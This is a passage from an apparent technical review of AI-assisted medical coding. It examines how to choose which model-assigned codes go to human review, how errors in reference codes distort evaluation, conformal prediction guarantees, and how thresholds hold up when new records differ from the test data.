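Ease of correction is a score from 0 to 1, the product of two judgements: whether the available evidence contains the right answer, and whether that evidence points to one clear correction.

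This formula is close to the cost rule. If a reviewer never replaces a right code with a wrong one, and "ease of correction" is the share of wrong codes the reviewer fixes, then the expected saving from a review is the chance of error × ease of correction × the cost of a wrong code. The cost rule subtracts the cost of the review from this saving. Park and colleagues instead divide the saving by the cost of the review, to get the most from a limited budget.

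Suppose two codes would each cost $200 if wrong. The first has a 60% chance of being wrong, but the note is so vague that a reviewer would fix only 20% of such errors. The second has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer would fix 90% of such errors. Reviewing the first saves $24 on average and reviewing the second saves $54, so the reviewer should check the second first, even though it is less likely to be wrong. If the second took 20 minutes to check and the first took five, the order would reverse, because reviewing the first would save more per minute.

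Park and colleagues tested their formula on 720 answers to questions about company accounts and scientific claims. Half were correct. The researchers had inserted errors into the other half, such as a changed number or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. The budget allowed for 144 answers, or 20%, to be reviewed. No people took part. The researchers counted an error as fixed if the answer containing it was selected for review and the benchmark's data supplied a definite correction.

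| How the 144 answers are chosen | Wrong answers reviewed, of 360 | Wrong answers fixed, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 72 | 32 |
| Highest estimated risk | 142 | 43 |
| Highest estimated review value | 144 | 102 |
| Best possible choice | 144 | 144 |

Almost all the answers that the risk and review-value rankings selected within the review budget were wrong, so the two rankings scored nearly the same on the usual measures of error ranking. But the review-value ranking led to more than twice as many corrections.

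Part of this gain comes from the design of the test. The formula gave its highest score for ease of correction to changed numbers, all of which the test counted as fixable, and its lowest to claims that overstated the scope of the evidence, none of which the test counted as fixable. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the type of error influenced both the ranking and the result. When they randomly altered the two judgements behind ease of correction by up to 0.3, the formula still led to more corrections 84% of the time. The gain was smaller with a better estimate of risk, which led to 84 corrections by itself and 120 as part of the formula. Every review had the same cost, so the test doesn't show whether dividing by cost helps.

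Despite this gain, the review-value ranking left all 60 overstated claims unreviewed in one run for which the researchers broke down the results by type of error. When they weighted errors by harm, it left more harm unreviewed than the risk ranking did. A hospital that used a similar formula might correct many small slips while missing serious errors in complicated records, because those records were hard to resolve.

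The test may understate how useful reviewers would be in coding, because it gave no credit for withdrawing a wrong answer without replacing it. If a model assigns a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have, the reviewer often only needs to delete the code.

### Who pays for a wrong code

All these rules need an estimate of the harm each wrong code does, and that estimate depends on whose losses the hospital counts. A wrong diagnosis that raises the payment for a stay by $200 moves that money from the insurer to the hospital, while the hospital loses $200 if the model misses a diagnosis worth that much. A false diagnosis can also stay in a patient's medical record, and a side effect miscoded in a clinical trial can mislead doctors who had no part in the trial.

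Suppose auditors find one in ten of the codes that wrongly add $200 to a hospital's payment, and the hospital must repay the money for those. Without a penalty, the hospital keeps an average of $180 per error, so it has no financial reason to spend $5 on a review. The penalty for each error found would have to be $3,800, on top of repayment, for the hospital's expected loss per error to match the insurer's $200. When a code worth $200 is missing, however, the hospital already loses the full $200, so the 12.5% threshold applies.

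A hospital that counted only its own money would therefore review doubtful omissions and accept doubtful additions. Even if the model made both kinds of error equally often, the bills would be too high on average. The American Hospital Association (AHA) points out in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospitals have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code correctly. Insurers have the opposite financial incentive, and the AHA accuses some of them of using automated rules to cut payments without reading the records. Whoever sets the threshold should state whose losses it takes into account.

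### The dispute over AI coding and insurers' costs

In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents 31 US health insurance companies, estimated that hospitals' use of AI coding tools had helped add $942 million to those companies' costs in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that $653 million of this came from secondary conditions, those other than the main reason for treatment. The analysis covered only patients admitted to hospital. The companies insure more than 100 million people, so the estimate comes to less than $10 a person over two years.

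The association's main evidence is that diagnoses increased without a matching increase in treatment. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025. Diagnoses of anaemia also rose, but blood transfusions did not. The association concludes that patients aren't sicker and that AI is finding more conditions to bill for.

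The AHA replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed to meaningfully assess" the tools' effects, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The AHA said patients are older and have more complex conditions, and that AI helps hospitals record those conditions properly. Companies that sell the tools also say the tools correct years of incomplete records, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

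In a fact sheet published a month before the estimate, the AHA reported that hospitals' case-mix index rose by about 5% from 2019 to 2024, and presented the index as a measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals calculate the index from their patients' payment groups, which depend on the codes, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. The AHA also argued that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. That could explain a gradual rise, but it less convincingly explains a 55% increase in one diagnosis in under three years among patients having the same kind of surgery.

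The insurers' evidence is also incomplete. Mild anaemia after surgery often needs no transfusion, so the additional diagnoses could be correct even if they made no difference to treatment. The association's head of data science, Luke Chalker, told CNBC that several factors contribute to the rise. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said some of the coding may be correct, though she thinks it more likely that technology is helping hospitals overstate how ill patients are (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

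The billing patterns in this dispute can't be used to test deferral, because insurance claims don't show which codes a model proposed, how confident it was or whether a person checked them. Even perfect deferral might not reduce the $942 million. If a blood test supports a diagnosis of mild anaemia, a reviewer would confirm the code, and the insurer would still pay more.

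## What counts as an error when coders disagree

Error ranking, calibration and residual error all depend on comparing the model's codes with reference codes. But a reference code can be wrong, and two competent coders can choose different codes for the same words. In a discharge summary presented by Cheng and colleagues, for example, the coder entered unspecified bipolar disorder although the note described a mild manic episode. If a model chose the more specific code, a test would count it as an error.

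### Where reference codes come from

The easiest reference codes to obtain are the ones a hospital has already used for billing, as in MIMIC. Professional coders chose them as part of their ordinary work. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, point out that researchers often treat MIMIC-III's codes as a gold standard although nobody has checked them a second time. Billing codes are still the usual choice. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) relies on both versions of MIMIC and acknowledges that other institutions may code differently.

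Old trial data often contain several coders' decisions about the same drug, so researchers can use the most frequent code as the reference, as Seedat and colleagues did for ALIGN. This removes occasional slips, but it can also turn a common mistake into the reference code. For example, coders in one trial gave the contraceptive Anovlar three different codes for the same route. G03AA covers contraceptives that combine two hormones in a constant dose, which fits Anovlar. G03AB covers those whose dose changes during the month, and G03FA covers similar hormones for other uses, such as treating menopausal symptoms. Coders in other trials also disagreed, using G03FA in one and G03AA in another. If G03FA was the most frequent code overall, a model that correctly chose G03AA would be marked wrong.

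Rare drugs may have no real majority code. Half of the codes in the lupus data appear no more than twice, so the "most frequent" code may be one person's choice.

Expert panels cost the most because several people have to study each case and resolve their disagreements, so researchers use them for hundreds of cases rather than hundreds of thousands.

### How often human coders are wrong

Gan and colleagues cite a review of 32 UK studies in which coders' median accuracy was 83.2% (range 50% to 98%). Some of the studies checked only the first three characters of a code, but most checked four, and many of the errors were in the fourth. Getting a whole record right is harder. In one UK study, coders got every code right in 54% of 50 cases, and a UK hospital averaged 67.5% over four months.

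*Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 survey by China's National Health Commission that put the average accuracy of diagnosis coding at about 66.6%. If a test's reference codes were that accurate, a model that coded every case correctly would appear to get about a third of its codes wrong.

Gao and colleagues, who built a system for coders and AI to work together, distinguish vague, wrong and missing diagnoses in hospital records. If the reference code is vague, such as a stroke code that doesn't specify whether the cause was a clot or a bleed, a more precise answer counts as an error. If the reference code is missing, a correct answer looks like an invented diagnosis.

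### Codes missing from MIMIC

Searle and colleagues looked for missing codes in MIMIC-III by running software that recognises medical terms on the list of diagnoses in each discharge summary. For the ten most common codes, they found possible omissions of between 0 and 35%. Hypertension, the most common, had 3,312 possible omissions, or 16%. A qualified coder and a PhD student checked 1,580 of the codes that the software had found but the hospital hadn't assigned, and judged 88% of them correct, so most of the possible omissions seem to be real.

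Missing codes can badly distort a test of deferral. Suppose hypertension is on the diagnosis list and the model assigns the code with a confidence of 0.99, but the hospital's coder left it out. The test records a highly confident error. In the earlier ten-code example, one such error made the ranking look worse than random deferral, so a few omissions could make a good uncertainty score look equally poor.

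MIMIC also has the reverse problem. Coders worked from the full chart, as *From Documents to Spans* (2026) explains, but the public release of MIMIC-IV leaves out some of the documents they used. Many codes therefore have no support in the text researchers give the model. Such a code may well be right, but a model or reviewer with only that text could only guess it.

Experts recoded some of the MIMIC-III charts from scratch to create a dataset called MDACE. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) reports that six of the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes never appear in MDACE. This doesn't prove that the original coders were wrong, because MDACE covers only a few hundred charts and software had to convert its experts' ICD-10 codes to ICD-9 for the comparison.

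### Clinicians and software on the same diagnoses

*Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) compared how clinicians and commercial software coded diagnoses from 100 outpatient letters at a hospital in Salford, England. Two rheumatologists assigned SNOMED CT codes to the diagnosis lists line by line, and so did the software. A panel of four clinicians then agreed on reference codes for 102 of the lines, with an outside doctor to settle disputes. The panel also rated how well each answer captured the doctor's meaning.

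| | Clinicians | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the panel, all lines | 78% | 62% |
| Exact match, lines with one diagnosis | 88% | 77% |
| Exact match, lines with several diagnoses | 21% | 0% |
| Rated good or acceptable by the panel | 98% | 88% |

The clinicians did better on every measure, but the software's error rate depends heavily on how an error is defined. It was 38% by exact match and 12% by the panel's ratings, so the panel could accept roughly two thirds of the software's mismatches. Others were plain mistakes, such as interpreting "RAD" as reactive airway disease in a line about a heart attack, where it referred to an artery.

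The comparison probably favours the clinicians somewhat, because the two original coders sat on the panel and the panel could see their codes. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the software, which is a reason for some caution about the ratings.

The two clinicians chose exactly the same codes for 73% of the lines they both coded, but for only 8% of those that needed several codes. If a test used one clinician's codes as the reference, the other clinician would have an error rate of 27%, even though the panel found nearly all of both clinicians' codes at least acceptable. An AI model with the same error rate might be just as good as that clinician, or it might be making serious mistakes.

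### What wrong reference codes do to a test

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 automated codes are truly wrong and 5% of the reference codes are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the codes divide up like this:

| Model's code | Reference code | Number of codes | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9,310 | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | 490 | Error |
| Wrong | Right | 190 | Error |
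| Wrong | Wrong, with a different code | 10 | Error |

The measured error is 690 in 10,000, or about 7%, and most of those 690 codes are right.

The effect on deferral is just as large. Suppose the developers raise the threshold, and the software now defers exactly the 200 wrong codes. The other 9,800 are all right, but the test still counts 490 of them (5%) as errors. The uncertainty score has flagged every real error, yet it appears to have flagged only 200 of 690, or 29%. Calibration also looks worse: if the model's average confidence was 98%, which is accurate, the test would make it look overconfident by about five points.

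A hospital that knew how often its reference codes were wrong could work backwards:

true error = (measured error − reference error) ÷ (1 − reference error)

With a measured error of 6.9% and a reference error of 5%, the true error is 2%. But this estimate depends heavily on the reference error, which is hard to measure. If the reference error were 4%, the true error would be 3%, and if it were 6%, the true error would be 1%.

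### When the model repeats the coders' mistakes

The formula fails if the model and the coders make the same mistakes, which is likely when the model was trained on those coders' records. If coders often leave out hypertension when a patient has many other, more serious conditions, the model will learn to leave it out too, and the test will count the omission as correct.

Suppose the model repeats all 500 of the coders' mistakes and makes 200 of its own on other codes:

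| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference codes that are wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Model's codes that are truly wrong | 2% | 7% |
| Measured error | 6.9% | 2% |

A hospital choosing between these two models by their test results would pick the worse one. Sending uncertain cases to human coders is unlikely to catch the shared mistakes, because a model is usually confident about a pattern that appears hundreds of times in its training data.

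Both problems probably affect tests on MIMIC. Searle and colleagues found more possible omissions in records with longer diagnosis lists (a correlation of 0.50), though a longer list also gives coders more chances to miss something. A model trained on MIMIC could learn this pattern of omissions. ALIGN didn't learn from the trial records, so it is less likely to share their coders' habits. Mistakes in the reference codes are therefore more likely to have raised its measured error than lowered it.

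### The doctor's doubt, the rules and the model

A doctor may be unsure of the diagnosis, the coding rules may allow more than one code, or the model's prediction may be uncertain even though the rules require a specific code. An uncertainty score can combine all three, but a hospital should respond to each differently.

In the US, the correct way to code "probable pneumonia" depends on whether the patient was admitted to hospital or seen as an outpatient. Coders follow the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027*, which took effect in October 2026. If a doctor still describes a diagnosis as "probable" or "possible" when a patient leaves hospital, the coder generally has to code it as if it were established. For an outpatient visit, the coder must leave out the uncertain diagnosis and code the symptoms or test results instead.

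| Setting | What the doctor wrote | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | Cough and fever, probable pneumonia | J18.9 (pneumonia) |
| Outpatient visit | Cough and fever, probable pneumonia | R05.9 (cough) and R50.9 (fever) |

The doctor might think there is a 70% chance of pneumonia in both cases, but the coding rules give a clear answer in each. A good coding model should give J18.9 a probability near 1 for the hospital stay and near 0 for the outpatient visit. If it gave 0.7 to match the doctor's estimate, the software might defer a code that needed no review.

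If the model can't tell whether the patient was an inpatient or an outpatient, it should be uncertain, but the hospital can fix that by adding the patient's admission status to the input. The note alone may not be enough, because the outpatient rules also cover patients who stay in hospital for observation without being formally admitted. Researchers can get the rule wrong too. Searle and colleagues studied a US hospital but write that coders can't code a "possible" diagnosis, which is the opposite of the US rule for inpatient stays.

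US coding rules let a coder list either of two diagnoses first if both equally explain why the patient needed to be in hospital and no other rule settles the order. The first diagnosis usually has the most influence on the payment group, so two coders can both follow the rules and produce different bills. Sending such a case to a reviewer would only replace one permitted answer with another. A hospital could avoid this with a local policy. The NHS's *National Clinical Coding Standards ICD-10 5th Edition* gives UK coders extra instructions for ambiguous areas, because differences in interpretation make the data less consistent.

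Medical experts may also accept a diagnosis that the rules don't allow a coder to add. In *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026), experts judged whether discharge summaries supported particular diagnoses. In one case, they accepted kidney failure because of the patient's medicines, and the paper gives anaemia inferred from a low haemoglobin level as another example of an implied diagnosis. But under the CDC guidelines, coders can't code an abnormal test result unless the doctor has indicated that it matters, though they may ask the doctor about it. The experts' standard makes sense for testing how well a model understands a note, but a hospital that used it to test billing codes would penalise a model for following the rules.

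### When a language model removes the doctor's doubt

A coding system that summarises a long note before choosing codes may drop the word "probable". *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, June 2026) measured how often this happens in summaries and in plain-language versions for patients, but didn't test coding. Its 1,200 clinical documents contained 9,184 statements about medical conditions, each labelled with how certain the writer was.

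The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, with and without an instruction to preserve uncertainty. The models often left conditions out altogether, so the table covers only the conditions that remained. It shows the range across the three models.

| Task | Original certainty kept | Changed to a definite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician | 43–46% | 38–42% |
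| Summary, told to preserve uncertainty | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Version for the patient | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, told to preserve uncertainty | 43–48% | 34–40% |

These figures are approximate, partly because this test has errors in its reference labels. Software labelled the statements, and when two of the researchers checked 891 labels, they found 82% accurate. More than a third of the statements were denials such as "no evidence of", so the results aren't only about hedged diagnoses. If the scoring recognised only the 91 expressions on the researchers' list, it would also have counted a hedge worded any other way as a definite statement. But the losses are large enough that at least some of them are probably real.

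The models can often identify hedged statements when prompted. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the certainty of single statements correctly 78% of the time, though it did worst on "possible" diagnoses.

If a summary changes "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the code for a US hospital stay is J18.9 either way, but the code for an outpatient visit will be wrong. The model would probably assign that wrong code with high confidence, since the summary contains a firm diagnosis, so the software wouldn't defer the case. A reviewer who saw only the summary would probably approve the code too. Developers should keep the original wording of each diagnosis available to both the model and the reviewer.

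### Ways to get better reference codes

One remedy is to have two people code every record independently. Searle and colleagues assumed five minutes per record and estimated that coding the 52,726 admissions in MIMIC-III this way would cost about $316,000 and take two coders 115 weeks. Gao and colleagues report that a coder in a Chinese hospital takes more than half an hour per case. At that pace, the work would cost about $2 million and take 14 years.

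Rechecking only some of the codes is much cheaper. In the example with independent mistakes, experts could review the 690 codes where the model and the reference differed. They would find that 490 of the model's codes were right, which would correct the measured error from 6.9% to 2%.

Shared mistakes are harder to find because the model and the reference agree on them, so experts also need to check a random sample of the codes where the two match. In the second example, 500 of the 9,800 matching codes are wrong. A sample of 300 should contain about 15 of these errors, enough to show that the measured error rate of 2% is far too low.

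When coders disagree, an adjudicator can decide, preferably without knowing which code came from the model. But agreement after adjudication isn't good evidence that the coding was easy or the rules were clear. Motzfeldt and colleagues report agreement of 0.97 (1 is perfect) for MDACE's inpatient charts, but this was after the adjudicators had settled the differences. Agreement between coders before adjudication is more useful for judging how far to trust a single coder's reference codes.

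Yang and colleagues left out any case that their experts couldn't resolve. This makes the reference answers more reliable, but it also removes some of the cases that a good system should defer. Developers could keep the unresolved cases in a separate group and check whether the model's uncertainty is higher for them.

If the rules allow several answers, the test can accept any of them. Developers should decide which codes are acceptable before they look at the model's answers, because otherwise they could reduce the error rate just by accepting more codes. Which codes are acceptable also depends on how people will use the data. Del-Pinto and colleagues note that a general arthritis code may be good enough for a study of all arthritis but not for finding patients with one type.

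Accepting several codes also changes what a confidence score should mean. Suppose 60% of coders would choose one acceptable code and 40% would choose another. A confidence of 0.6 in the first code matches the share of coders who would choose it, but greatly understates the chance that it is acceptable. A model calibrated against single reference codes would therefore defer many cases in which either code was acceptable.

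Another option is to give partial credit for codes that are close to the reference code in the classification, which can show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Gan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the PLM-ICD classifier on MIMIC-IV as the number of codes its list shared with the reference list, divided by the number of distinct codes across the two lists. Accuracy was 42% for full ICD-10 codes and 51% for the first three characters, so some errors were only in the later characters.

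But the distance between two codes in a classification is an unreliable measure of how serious an error is. In the outpatient-letter study, one clinician coded "mild colitis" as "disorder of colon", which is only one step from the correct code, but the panel rejected it as too vague. Nearly a third of the answers the panel rated "acceptable" were more than three steps from the correct code. Reviewers also must either change a code or leave it alone, so developers who give partial credit still need to decide which near misses count as errors.

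## Whether a tested threshold holds for new records

A hospital chooses its threshold using old records whose correct codes it knows, then applies it to new records without knowing their correct codes. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, offers a guarantee for this step, but only if the new records resemble the old ones. In its usual form, the guarantee doesn't limit residual error.

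### Split conformal prediction with nine records

Conformal prediction, which Seedat and colleagues suggest adding to ALIGN, replaces the model's single code with a list of candidate codes, called a prediction set. In the split version, developers keep some coded records, the calibration set, out of training and use them to work out how long the lists need to be. The method works even when the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated.

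Suppose the calibration set has nine drug entries and the developers want the right code on the list 80% of the time.

1. For each entry, they look up the confidence the model gave to the reference code, even if the model preferred another code.
2. They subtract that confidence from 1. The result, the nonconformity score, is high when the model gave the right code little confidence.
3. They sort the nine scores and take the one in position 0.8 × (9 + 1), which is the eighth. If the position isn't a whole number, they round up.
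4. For each new entry, the prediction set contains every code whose own score is no higher than that one.

If the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.26, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.95, the eighth is 0.60, so the set includes every code with confidence of at least 0.40. In the earlier ALIGN example, metformin would get one candidate (0.97) and aspirin two (0.50 and 0.45).

If nothing distinguishes the new record from the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest. Statisticians call the records exchangeable when shuffling the old and new ones together would not change the probabilities.

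Small calibration sets limit what developers can promise. With nine calibration cases, a 95% target would require the tenth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so every prediction set would have to contain every code. A 95% target needs at least 19 cases. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, a study of cancer images, also gives an upper limit on the average share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer. The limit is the target plus 1 ÷ (number of calibration cases + 1), so with 999 cases and a 95% target, the average is between 95% and 95.1%. This average is over many possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 999 cases, the true share would usually be between 94% and 96%.

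ALIGN's candidate lists often lack the right code. Even with GPT-4o, this happened for 16–18% of drugs. The model gives a missing code zero confidence, so its nonconformity score is 1, the maximum. A 95% target would push the threshold to 1, and each prediction set would have to include the whole classification. ALIGN would need better candidate lists before conformal prediction could produce small prediction sets at that target.

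### What the guarantee leaves out

An obvious way to use prediction sets for deferral is to accept an entry when its set has one candidate and defer it otherwise. The hospital then needs to know how often the single candidates are right, but the guarantee covers only the average over all sets. These invented figures are for 1,000 entries and a 95% target:

| Prediction set | Entries | Sets containing the right code | Share |
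|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 700 | 651 | 93% |
| Two or more candidates | 300 | 299 | 99.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The sets contain the right code exactly as often as the target requires, but 7% of the automated codes are wrong. This is possible because the longer sets nearly always contain the right code, which offsets the errors among sets with a single candidate.

The guarantee does set a loose limit on residual error. At worst, all the failures are among the accepted codes, so the average residual error can be as high as the permitted failure rate divided by coverage. Here that is 5% ÷ 70%, or 7.1%. If only a tenth of entries had a single candidate, up to half of those candidates could be wrong.

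In a statistics blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica (2024) warns that the details of such guarantees can get lost when people explain them to others. It would be easy to tell a hospital that a system is "95% guaranteed" without mentioning that the 95% refers to lists of possible answers.

Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, tested prediction sets on Portuguese death certificates. Their model, a small version of Llama 3.2, assigns each certificate one ICD-10 code for the underlying cause of death. A prediction set instead lists the codes that might be correct. The researchers aimed for 90% of lists to include the correct code, because stricter targets made the lists much longer. At 90%, the large majority of certificates got a single code, which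 the researchers suggest would suit a system where people review only some of the cases. But the guarantee allows 10% of all lists to miss the correct code, and those misses could all be in single-code lists. If 80% of certificates had one code, up to 12.5% of those codes could be wrong. The study doesn't report the error rate for single-code lists, which such a system would need.

### Limiting errors among the accepted codes

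Other methods limit residual error itself. Developers choose a maximum, such as 5%, and look for the threshold that accepts the most codes while staying under it. A threshold with an error rate below 5% on the test records may still exceed 5% on new ones, because the test records may have been easier by chance. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a method, COIN, that replaces the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still reasonably consistent with the test results.

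The table shows how this works for three thresholds, again with invented counts. The last column gives the upper bound at 95% confidence.

| Codes accepted | Wrong codes | Error in the test | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 700 | 26 | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 5.9% |

All three thresholds look safe judging by test error alone, but only the strictest supports a claim that the error rate on new records is under 5%. With that threshold, the hospital must review 200 more codes than with the most lenient one.

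When developers try many thresholds, luck becomes a problem again, because each threshold has its own small chance of passing when it shouldn't. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Learn then Test, a method that corrects for this. A simple correction is to set the order of the tests in advance, from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and stop at the first failure. Here the threshold that accepts 600 codes would pass and the one that accepts 700 would fail, so the developers would use the first and never test the one that accepts 800.

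Some methods guarantee only that the error rate will be below the limit on average, so a particular hospital could still end up above it. Conformal risk control, one of the best known, also requires an error measure that either only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. Residual error can do both. In the earlier ten-code example, it rose to 20% and then fell to 14% as the software accepted more codes.

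### Two versions of one study

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) shows how much the choice of guarantee matters. Its models extract medical facts from text, such as a side effect on a drug label or a finding in a chest X-ray report. This isn't clinical coding, but the software similarly accepts or defers each fact. The confidence score is an average of the token probabilities.

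In the first version of the paper, the method guarantees that the software keeps at least 90% of the correct facts. Keeping 90% means deferring roughly a tenth of the correct facts, whether the model is good or bad. The software deferred only 9–13% of all facts, which the researchers call manageable, but this low rate is almost no evidence of safety.

When GPT-4.1 extracted findings that radiologists had described as uncertain, only 30.5% were right, and the software deferred 13.4% of them. Even if every deferred finding was wrong, about 65% of the accepted ones were wrong too.

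The revised version, from March 2026, limits the share of errors among the accepted facts instead, and the deferral rates change completely:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What the method aims for | Keep 90% of correct facts | At most 10% errors among accepted facts |
| X-ray findings deferred, Llama 4 Maverick | 10–11%, depending on type | 19.6% |
| X-ray findings deferred, GPT-4.1 | 9–13%, depending on type | 59.3% |

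With an error limit of 5%, neither model could accept a useful share of the X-ray findings. On drug labels, GPT-4.1 got only 2.3% of facts wrong overall, so it met the limit without deferring any. But three sections of the labels, taken separately, required deferring between 41% and 100% of their facts to meet it. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would have accepted all the facts in those sections.

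The revised method also missed its 90% target in testing, with about 87–88% of the accepted X-ray findings correct. The shortfall could be due to chance, because the test used only 100 reports and findings from the same report tend to be right or wrong together. Still, the result is a reason to check a guarantee on separate records before relying on it.

The version Shrestha and Kim published as a book chapter in July 2026 still gives the 9–13% figure in its abstract. A reader who uses that figure to plan staff time could underestimate the work severalfold. Shrestha and Kim also cite an earlier use of conformal prediction in clinical coding, by Snyder and Brodsky in 2024, but that journal article is only two pages long.

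### When new records stop resembling the old ones

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, which clinical coding data regularly violate. In the Portuguese study, the model got 80.6% of full codes right on certificates held back from its training period, January 2014 to June 2021, but only 74.7% on certificates from the following six months. Coutinho and colleagues conclude that the model still generalises well, which seems fair for tracking broad causes of death. But if its codes were accepted unchecked, the later certificates would contain about 30% more errors than those from the training period.

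That test left out 64 codes that had never appeared in the earlier data. They occurred on 71 certificates, and the model coded one of those correctly. When a classification gains new codes, as ICD-10-CM does most years, old records can't be used to test how the model will handle them. The model may well assign the nearest old code with high confidence.

Coding rules also change while the codes stay the same. France's centre for cause-of-death statistics, CépiDc, used to have a person choose between two codes for "intracerebral haemorrhage", one for injuries and one for other causes. To save time, it then made the non-injury code automatic. *Rapport de Production sur les causes de décès en 2022* (Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff rechecked 103 certificates that also mentioned an external cause, such as a fall. They changed the underlying cause of death on 17% and other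 codes on 72%.

Records from another hospital differ in abbreviations, patients and templates, and any of these differences can change both the errors and the confidence scores. Changing the model also changes the scores, even on the same records. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate on the same X-ray reports, but GPT-4.1 had to defer three times as many findings to meet the same limit. A hospital should therefore choose its threshold again for each new model version.

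Retraining on recent records probably helps. CépiDc retrained its neural network partway through coding the 2022 deaths, using some certificates that people had just coded. On the certificates that its older rule-based software couldn't code, the AI system agreed with human coders 83.8% of the time for 2022 and 80.0% for 2016. The Portuguese model was not retrained in this way, but the two tasks differ too much to be sure that this explains the gap between their results.

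Another approach, included in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), is to adjust the threshold after each case based on whether the output was right. A coding system gets this feedback on its automated codes only if someone checks some of them.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed deferral rate

When records get harder, a hospital that always defers codes below 0.9 confidence will get different results from one that always defers the least confident 20%. Suppose that in testing, 800 of 1,000 codes had confidence above 0.9, and 3% of those were wrong. The other 200 had lower confidence, and 30% of those were wrong. Both rules would defer the same 200 codes in this test.

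If new records are harder to code, the model might give lower confidence scores, so that 400 codes now fall below 0.9. Alternatively, 800 codes might still have high confidence even though 8% of them are wrong.

| New records | Rule | Codes deferred | Wrong automated codes | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in testing | Either | 200 | 24 of 800 | 3% |
| Harder, and confidence falls | Fixed threshold | 400 | 18 of 600 | 3% |
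| Harder, and confidence falls | Fixed deferral rate | 200 | 78 of 800 | 9.75% |
| Harder, but confidence stays high | Either | 200 | 64 of 800 | 8% |

The second and third rows assume that error rates within each confidence band stay the same, and that the fixed rate selects at random from the 400 doubtful codes. When the new records are harder, a fixed threshold doubles the reviewers' work, while a fixed rate leaves more undetected errors in the data.

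A sudden rise in the number of codes below the threshold is a useful warning, and a hospital with a fixed deferral rate can watch for it too. But the error rate can change while that number stays steady, as in the last row, where nothing in the model's output has changed.

Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues (2023) explain in *Methodological note on final 2018-2019 cause of death data* that CépiDc used something close to a fixed rate for deaths in 2018 and 2019. Using data from 2016 and 2017, they calculated what share of certificates in each weak category people would have to code, starting with those with the lowest confidence, for 90% of the category to be right. They then applied those shares to the later years.

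Coders finished the first batch, but had time for only 64% of the second batch for 2018 and 82% for 2019. The evaluation used certificates from 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2021, so it couldn't detect anything unusual about 2018 and 2019.

### Estimating the remaining error from confidence

A hospital could try to track residual error on new records from the model's confidence, using the formula in the calibration section. Oni and colleagues tested this in their November 2026 study of cancer treatment histories. They compared the estimated error with the true error as simulated reviewers worked through the patients. They defined error as the number of unreviewed patients with at least one wrong decision, divided by the total number of patients, reviewed and unreviewed.

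| Source of the estimate | Share reviewed when true error reached 5% | Share reviewed when estimated error reached 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's stated confidence | About 63% | 84% |
| Clinicians' earlier decisions on similar cases | 42% | 56% |

A team that relied on stated confidence would have reviewed another 21% of the patients after reaching its goal, probably because the researchers multiplied GPT-5-mini's ratings for each patient. The individual ratings were high, but the average patient had nearly six treatment changes, and six ratings of 9 out of 10 multiply to 0.53. This would imply that almost half of such patients had an error, when the true share over all patients was about 30%.

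The same problem would arise with hospital records, because small errors in the confidence of each code add up over a long record. Here the errors made the team too cautious, but if the model were overconfident in each decision, they could just as easily make the team stop too early.

The estimate based on clinicians' decisions was much better. When it reached 5%, the true error was 2.1%, and the true error stayed at or below 5% in all 100 simulated groups. But each group contained 100 of the same 136 patients, so the groups overlapped heavily and are weaker evidence than 100 separate groups would be. The method also assumes that the decisions clinicians have reviewed resemble unreviewed ones of the same type.

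The error rate also depends on which patients are counted. When 56% of patients had been reviewed, an error rate of 2.1% across all patients meant nearly 5% among those not reviewed. A hospital that wants to know what share of its automated records are wrong would need the higher figure.

### Why an audit has to be random

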